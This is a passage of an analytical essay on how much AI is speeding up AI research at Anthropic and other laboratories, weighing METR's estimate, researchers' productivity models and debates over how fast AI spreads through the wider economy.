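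People have become a bottleneck as a result. Anthropic's engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have more ideas than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer now reads every code change. When Anthropic tested it on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website, so it can take over only part of the checking.

### What eight times as much code implies

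Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if each line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa assumed that they used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning and reading, and that AI helps only with the code. In the simplest version of the model, the two halves count equally, so

speed-up = 8^½ × 1^½ ≈ 2.8

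The answer hardly changes if code can replace a researcher's other work more or less easily. The table shows the results of Kwa's model for three values of σ, which here measures that ease of replacement rather than how easily labour can replace computing power.

| σ | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
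| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

When code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers move to that other work once coding becomes quick. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough to produce eight times as much. The difference in coding speed and the difference in time spent coding nearly cancel.

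The weak point is the assumption about the value of a line of code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase in output to 4.4-fold and the speed-up to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is of little use, the speed-up is only about 1.5. Kwa doubted that longer code explained most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output reached 2.5 times the old level, and output then more than tripled in half a year. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up was about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagreed.

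Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in March 2026, when the median answer among 130 of them was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing, and its use of questions that people find hard to answer accurately. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That trial used much weaker models, but it is a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

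Even an accurate measure of how much faster researchers work would not show how much faster AI is progressing, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so researchers working 2.8 times as fast would speed up progress only 1.8 times. Finding out whether progress has sped up requires measuring the models that the research produces.

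### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

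The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it had risen since.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
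| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making almost two years of progress in one. METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that the speed-up is smaller than 1.9 times, but the second might not.

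METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. It also found that AI working without people could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

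Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of METR's key evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and METR's reasons for crediting AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

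The process had other weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement on trust more than usual, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

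### The August risk report and the threshold

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above two plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

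The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company crosses it when it observes or expects overall progress at that rate and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

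In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. It based this claim on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it adds little to METR's measurement as evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

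### A jump, a late start or a loop

One large jump partway through the year would also steepen a line drawn through the scores of Anthropic's models, so a faster average pace over one year does not necessarily mean that improvements are speeding up further improvements.

The public models could fit a jump at Claude Mythos with the same pace before and after it. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models in METR's data don't fit this pattern, because they continued to improve quickly after Mythos. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. But a jump may still account for part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If this is right, the lasting speed-up is smaller than METR's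 headline figure, but with so few models on the graph, it is hard to tell these possibilities apart.

Another explanation does not involve automated research. After METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, that Anthropic had caught up with a change OpenAI made earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's pace did not double until late 2025. If coding agents had doubled the pace again, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. Epoch AI had separately found that reasoning models' performance jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as that of other models.

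This explanation would also account for the 1.4 in METR's table. The earlier period began in March 2024, so when all developers are included, it already contains much of OpenAI's faster progress, which makes the later period look less exceptional. METR's view is partly compatible with this explanation, since METR thinks something other than AI helped in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's evidence on that point is redacted.

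The next few models should make it easier to tell why Anthropic's pace rose. If the cause was large-scale training in reasoning, the pace should stay near its new level, or fall when the company can no longer expand that training so quickly. If the cause was AI research assistance, the pace should rise again with each better assistant.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace, the researchers themselves must be working about ten times as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps.

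The first step separates the two sources of growth in AI capabilities, training compute and algorithms. Let *c* be the contribution of compute to annual growth (on a logarithmic scale) and *s* the contribution of algorithms. If total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. Their new contribution *s′* satisfies *c* + *s′* = 2(*c* + *s*), so

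*s′* / *s* = 2 + *c* / *s*

Algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast as before if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, or 3 times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, then uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

The second step converts the speed-up in algorithmic progress into an increase in labour. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so research output is the square root of their product. If compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

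The third step accounts for the fact that ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, Anthropic hired enough people and bought enough computers to offset the rising difficulty and keep progress steady. When progress is twice as fast, it uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, and the company can't double its rate of hiring to match. AI's help therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the labour gain might be about tenfold after several months of this, though she considers a much higher or lower figure plausible.

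| Step | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| From overall progress to algorithms | Algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast | METR's estimate is about right, AI caused most of the speed-up, and growth in compute did not change |
| From algorithms to labour | 4 to 9 times the labour | Labour and experiments matter equally, and each can partly replace the other |
| From the start of the speed-up to today | About 10 times the labour | Algorithms get harder to improve at a rate Cotra had to estimate |

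Tenfold labour here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, including the reading, thinking and talking. It does not mean ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speed by hiring any number of people.

She notes that the figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models. This is weak support, because developers have badly misjudged their own speed before. The rise from fourfold in the March poll to twelvefold in the newer reports might be real, since the two concern different models, but nobody has tested either figure.

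The result is very sensitive to the first step. If the true speed-up is 1.4-fold, the figure for all developers, and AI caused 80% of it, then AI has raised the overall pace by a factor of 1.32. By the same arithmetic, algorithms improve 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, which requires only 2.2 to 2.7 times the labour before the third step. That is close to what Kwa inferred from the code. Even if METR's main estimate is right, Kwa's figure can still be roughly correct for the spring, because his figure leaves out help with tasks other than coding and Anthropic has had better models since. Both methods indicate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers considerably faster, but they don't show whether the factor is nearer 2 or 10.

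The second step could fail in the other direction. If a shortage of experiments strictly limits research, then METR must have overestimated the speed-up or credited AI with too much of it.

### Does the speed-up compound?

Doubling the pace of research once would cut a four-year gap between human-level and superhuman AI to two years. The gap would shrink further only if AI's help kept outpacing the rising difficulty of research.

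Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings made him think the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models seems to have greatly increased useful labour.

Davidson changed his mind less about the second link. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of experiments would stop extra labour from having much effect. But Davidson had always found it more plausible that the shortage would start to matter at three or five times the old pace, and it still could. Some algorithms may also be useful only in larger models, and copies can't discover those until the company has enough chips to train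 such models. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence against both worries.

For the third link, Davidson took account of the gains from reinforcement learning. If progress sped up partly because AI had become easier to improve, the same research effort now produces more progress. He thought this link only slightly stronger than before because he assumed that most of the acceleration came from extra labour. Anyone who doubts that assumption has reason to consider the link stronger, since the acceleration must then have come largely from something else.

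Davidson concluded that AI would probably automate its own research sooner than he had expected, but that progress with a fixed amount of compute might or might not keep accelerating afterwards. Even if it didn't, he expected full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reacted more strongly. Even the most aggressive version of the forecast they had published less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. After METR's assessment, all of them expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

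Several of their methods extend recent trends without further acceleration and still give dates of 2027 or 2028, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on compounding, but it does depend heavily on METR's figures. When they kept only the runs of their main model that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, the median date for automated researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the predicted dates later. They had not yet worked out why their earlier forecast missed the acceleration, so it's hard to know whether the adjusted model will predict the next year any better.

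### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind's evidence is the main reason to hesitate. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

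A high share of AI-written code is therefore not enough to speed up progress. AI was writing more than half the code at both companies, but only Anthropic's pace had clearly risen. The 88% may help to explain Google DeepMind's result, but it doesn't measure how much work people did. An engineer counts as a contributor whether they correct one line or design the whole change. Anthropic's people also direct and review much of the code that Claude writes, so the companies may differ less than they appear to from their headline figures.

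The laboratories also measure progress with different indexes, and a large organisation may take longer to adapt its work to agents. A simpler explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training late, so its rise fell within METR's comparison period. Google DeepMind's steady line fits that explanation well, but it also fits the view that the company's agents were not yet good enough to help its researchers as Claude was helping Anthropic's.

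The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two accounts could both be true if the agents improved a great deal that autumn, or if AI had taken over work that would otherwise have slowed progress. Cotra's third step implies that a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace steady. But an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend, so the October report deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes newer figures.

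### What would separate tools and copies from better models

Even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, that wouldn't show how much of the gain came from tools and copies, because the company improved its models at the same time. Claude Code came out with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rise in code output in 2025 could be due to either. In 2026, agents worked alone for longer and delegated more to other agents, but the models had also become much better at both.

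A laboratory's results may also depend as much on computing power as on the model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. A laboratory can therefore run far more copies than outsiders can, and for far longer.

One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to isolating the model's contribution. For every release, the company asks the new Claude model to speed up the same code for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. If the scaffold and token allowance stayed the same, better models account for the whole improvement. To measure the value of tools, Anthropic could run Opus 4 again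 with the best current scaffold. If Opus 4 then made the code 30 times as fast, the older model could have achieved most of the gain with better tools, and its overhang would have been very large.

The project on weak supervisors could provide a similar test for copies. Anthropic could give one agent the same $18,000 and no time limit. If that agent also closed 97% of the gap, running agents in parallel would have saved time without making the system more capable.

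Both tests use problems with a clear score, however, and real AI research involves choosing problems as well as solving them. A fuller experiment would assign real research projects at random to different combinations of three conditions:

| What varies | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Last year's best model | The current best model |
| Tools | A chat window and a way to run code | The company's full scaffold, with access to its files and past experiments |
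| Copies | One agent at a time | As many agents as the researcher wants |

There are eight combinations. Every project would get the same amount of computing power, which would cover both its experiments and running its agents. A separate team that did not know the conditions would then test each new training method in a fresh run and measure how much computing power it saved.

Suppose that similar projects typically differ by a factor of two in how much they achieve. A rough calculation suggests that about 100 projects would usually be enough to detect a 1.5-fold effect of the model, the tools or the copies, because every project contributes to all three comparisons. About 400 projects would be needed to find out whether copies help the new model 1.5 times as much as they help the old one. This second result matters more for takeoff, because a one-time gain shortens the gap only if it is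 larger for stronger models.

To test whether the gains compound, Anthropic would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models and see whether AI's total contribution kept growing faster than the difficulty of the research. Some teams would have to work with worse tools than their competitors. Anthropic could limit this disadvantage by drawing the projects from ideas it otherwise has no capacity to pursue.

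## How fast AI spreads through the economy

A laboratory can start using a new model the day training ends, but other firms must first decide whether to trust it, then connect it to their own systems and change how their staff work. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, took decades for electricity, and some researchers expect it to take decades for AI too. If they are right, tools and copies could make a system superhuman in the laboratory years before it had much effect on most of the economy. Whether slow diffusion would also delay superhuman AI itself is a separate question.

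### Four, thirteen and forty years

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, November 2023) is a three-hour written debate about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. Erdil recalled in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that each answer was about three times the one before.

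Since 2020, Cotra had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive laboratory results would turn into valuable products. The products of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021. She compared language models to self-driving cars, where computer vision had seemed good enough years earlier except in rare or hostile conditions. Handling those conditions took bigger models and a lot of tinkering. She expected language models to have similar trouble with strange inputs and with learning unfamiliar things from a few examples. She thought developers could overcome these problems, but probably not all of them within four years.

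Erdil's doubts were more general. He gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's, which forecasts AI from computing power, captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra; otherwise, he saw no other clear route to human-level AI and expected a much longer wait. In his median scenario, training runs grew for five to ten years and then ran into supply shortages. After ten years, a leading laboratory might earn $30 billion a year, and the AI industry would look much like today's technology industry. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately.

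The three also disagreed about how to allow for unexpected obstacles. Hofstadter's law, a joke among programmers, is that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo's opponents applied it as a multiplier, which added many years to a long forecast. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years, arguing that the law corrects plans made by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody allows for it by halving the slope of a steady trend in computer chips.

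The debate was about when AI *could* do the jobs, not when it would be doing them, so slow adoption could affect the answer only indirectly. Cotra took the shortage of good products as a sign that the models had weaknesses their test scores didn't show. Kokotajlo thought it mostly showed that companies need time to fix problems and find customers. The disagreement matters for takeoff because hidden weaknesses would slow AI research too, whereas a shortage of customers would not.

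### The laboratory as its own customer

Kokotajlo conceded that he had expected AI companies to move faster than they did. But he thought much of the delay came from making products suitable for the general public. A laboratory that uses its own model doesn't need to win customers, and its engineers can put up with a clumsy tool. He therefore expected laboratories to use AI engineers much sooner than the rest of the economy would. He also thought that a model able to work as a remote engineer could do much of the tedious work of integrating itself into the company.

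Cotra agreed that the laboratories would be first, but she expected a slower start. She thought a system that seemed to do an OpenAI engineer's job would not immediately make research ten times faster, because people would have to fit the first versions into their work, use them to build better versions and then reorganise the work around those.

She also expected these systems to be narrow. She thought training would give them coding instincts, much as a grizzly bear is born with instincts for catching salmon, but not a person's ability to learn a completely new job. Such a system could speed up AI research but still be a poor replacement for most other workers. If she is right, AI research would accelerate before the economy did, even if every firm were eager to adopt AI.

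Revenue gives a rough test of whether Cotra or Kokotajlo was closer. Cotra said that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion a year would be easier than growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and that doubling the pace of AI research seemed at least as big a change as the latter. Kokotajlo thought the doubling could come much earlier, while many easy improvements remained. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached about $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). METR estimated that autumn that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, when the growth from $100 billion to $10 trillion had barely begun.

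This evidence favours Kokotajlo's view, though it comes from only one company. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up when AI was writing most of its code, so a laboratory can adopt its own models quickly without benefiting much at first.

### How the forecasts have fared

In the debate, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario. Each forecaster then gave the probability they would assign to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 after seeing events reach each stage.

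| Stage and date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4, which can also use a screen and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: developers train it as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model with a better scaffold | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat it as a co-worker, and some say it doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
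| 5. Early 2026: it does almost all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's leap at the fifth stage depended on taking "almost all" to mean that AI did nearly everything needed to run the laboratory. He said he might not change his mind at all if AI did only the research and couldn't take over the company's other work.

In a 2026 comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world was roughly at stage 4 of the scenario, a few months late. The main difference was that models still didn't learn continually from their work. Erdil replied that he must have pictured something more impressive when he gave 30%. He put events at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, and said that only the 90th or above would have justified such a large update. Another commenter thought the description fitted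 programmers but doubted it fitted other people, who mostly weren't handing over their passwords and errands.

A fourth participant noticed that the scenario matched events quite well if every stage took 1.7 times as long. Kokotajlo's opponents had wanted a multiplier, but this one is small. Stretching the last stage by the same factor would put superintelligence in mid-2028. Kokotajlo pointed out that the scenario was a thought experiment and was faster than his real forecast, which had a median of 2027 for AGI.

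The original forecasts can't be scored yet, since even Kokotajlo's four years don't end until November 2027. But Erdil's timelines for some milestones were clearly too long. He expected it to take ten years for a company to earn more than $30 billion a year from AI. If two companies together earn $100 billion a year, at least one of them has passed that mark, in less than three years. He also thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it reached that standard in less than two. Erdil later cut his median forecast for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He didn't cut it further because AI's ability to stay coherent and pursue goals over long tasks had improved at about the rate he expected.

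Cotra shortened her forecast too, because agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. But she had again been too optimistic about use outside programming. She had expected to have an assistant that could book flights and reserve restaurants before agents could do hour-long coding tasks, but the coding came first. She said her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's if she had got the assistant as well as the faster progress in coding.

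### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the diffusion objection into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and people's adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

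*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) further divides adoption into a stage when individuals learn to use a product and a later stage when organisations and laws change. The second stage is less predictable because it often requires many people to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

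Access to AI can spread faster than its use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

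The figure for reasoning models also shows how quickly some barriers can fall. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began switching to a reasoning model automatically, and use rose sharply without users having to learn anything. A software update can't remove a hospital's legal liability, so how fast a product spreads depends heavily on which kind of barrier is holding it back.

Narayanan (2026) argues in a July keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that unreliable agents also slow adoption. An agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A company can safely automate work with the first agent but not the second, and the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined didn't distinguish between them. The team assessed reliability by measuring consistency, resistance to small changes, awareness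 of mistakes and how much damage failures did. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Unreliable agents are less of a problem in AI research than in a bank or a hospital, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. A laboratory can rerun an experiment or discard bad code. Unreliability therefore explains slow diffusion better than it explains slow takeoff, although it affects both.

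Narayanan also estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of software work. The other two parts were deciding what to build, and testing, installing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, making a third of a job instantaneous makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two parts may be growing as coding gets cheaper.

None of this rules out rapid progress in the laboratory. In the keynote, Narayanan said that AI companies could achieve recursive self-improvement without suddenly putting everyone out of work. In the most recent statement of the view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society.

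They doubt that AI can already take over research. When they gave leading agents open-ended research problems, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models and scaffolds, which would show whether better tools change the result. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole theory is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

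### Revenue, users and productivity

AI revenue has grown much faster than one would expect if AI were to take decades to spread through the economy. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubted that this could last, partly because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers.

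Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users. More than a billion people now use AI, but that number includes people who ask one question a month. A company that pays more each quarter is probably getting something useful, though some of the spending may go to experiments it will later abandon.

Even so, $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.1% of the roughly $100 trillion world economy. It is also 1% of the $10 trillion a year that Davidson thought AI could add once it could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. If revenue kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would reach $10 trillion in about three years. Growth will probably slow well before then, but the economic effects would take several decades only if growth slowed soon.

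American productivity shows no sign of a boom. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but a boom would be surprising this early anyway. If customers gained twice what they paid for AI, the benefit would be about 0.2% of world output, which is hard to distinguish from the other things that move productivity from year to year.

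The figures are even weaker evidence about takeoff. A laboratory with a few thousand employees could double the speed of its research and still be far too small to affect national statistics.

### Programmers with and without AI

AI has spread furthest in programming, and a 2025 METR trial measured its effect on how quickly developers work. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

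These developers knew their code so well that an AI assistant added little to what they knew, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and correcting it. The trial is good evidence that a capable model doesn't automatically save time.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the result seemed to have reversed. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither difference was statistically significant. A more basic problem was that some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Both kinds of selection probably made AI look less useful than it was, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

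The trouble recruiting programmers willing to work without AI is evidence of rapid adoption. Within about a year of AI slowing down a group of expert programmers, many of their peers wouldn't give it up. That doesn't prove it made them much faster, since the first group also believed AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

Two software projects from 2026 give clearer evidence that AI can speed up programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support and an AI bill of about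 $120,000. The engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which implies that AI made it roughly three to seven times faster.

AI agents are unusually well suited to rewriting existing software. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can compare the two automatically. In Narayanan's terms, there is little to decide and much of the testing is easy, so coding makes up far more than a third of the job. A company designing a new product for customers who don't know what they want should expect a smaller gain from agents.

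In AI research, anyone can check a faster version of training code by timing it and confirming that it gives the same results, but the choice of which idea to pursue next can't be checked this way. This may partly explain why laboratories can produce several times as much code without making progress several times as fast.

### Scarce chips and government holds

For now, the supply of computing power limits how much of the economy copies of an AI could take over, however willing employers are to use them. Todd estimates that all the computing power in the world could do the work of only about 100 million people at GPT-5's level of ability. That is about 2% of the world's working-age population, and it would leave no computing power for training new models. Newer chips and more efficient models will raise the number.

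The same limit constrains AI research much less. A laboratory with 1% of that computing power could run the equivalent of a million workers, far more than the research staff of any AI company, although these workers would also need chips for their experiments.

Running costs have been a smaller obstacle than some people feared in 2023. A commenter on *AI Timelines* worried that human-level AI would cost around $200 an hour to run because it would need much more computing power than GPT-4. A reply put the figure nearer $15, since part of the extra computing power would go into longer training rather than a bigger model. By 2026, according to Todd, Claude could do some hour-long coding tasks for about 30 cents, compared with $30 for a person.

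Low costs can make chips scarcer, however, because more people want to use them. The price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Todd thinks a true human-level AI remote worker could eventually push the price of a chip from about $2 an hour towards an office worker's wage of about $50. Ordinary firms would then drop the less valuable uses. An AI company that owned its chips could keep them for research if it thought that was worth more, so a shortage could slow diffusion while takeoff continued.

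Governments can also hold back a release. In 2023 Kokotajlo assumed that governments and cautious companies would delay AI by no more than a year in total, while Cotra expected regulation and public pressure to cause delays, as they do with any important technology. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the first serious cases. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

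These delays lasted weeks, which matters when new models come out every two or three months. If every model is held for 30 days, customers are always a month behind, but the interval between models stays the same. The developer can usually keep using a model internally during the delay, so the delay widens the gap between what the developer can do and what everyone else can. To slow takeoff itself, a government would have to restrict how companies use their models in research or how they train the next ones.

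### Superhuman ability and economic change

Even Kokotajlo expected the economy to lag behind AI's abilities. In a comment on *AI Timelines*, he listed four events in the order he thought likely: AI becomes able to do 99% of remote work, becomes able to overpower humanity, becomes able to do 99% of all work including physical jobs, and actually does that work. He thought the first three might happen within a year, or even a month, and that the fourth would take longer. His four-year forecast was for the first event only, so a slow economy in 2028 would not refute it.

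Narayanan accepts a similar separation but thinks it makes a laboratory breakthrough much less important. A superhuman system could propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but the trials that show whether the drug works often take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan concludes that superintelligence can't come from the laboratory alone, since people take it to include the ability to cure diseases. But the trials would delay the cure, and a system could be superhuman at most cognitive work long before they ended.

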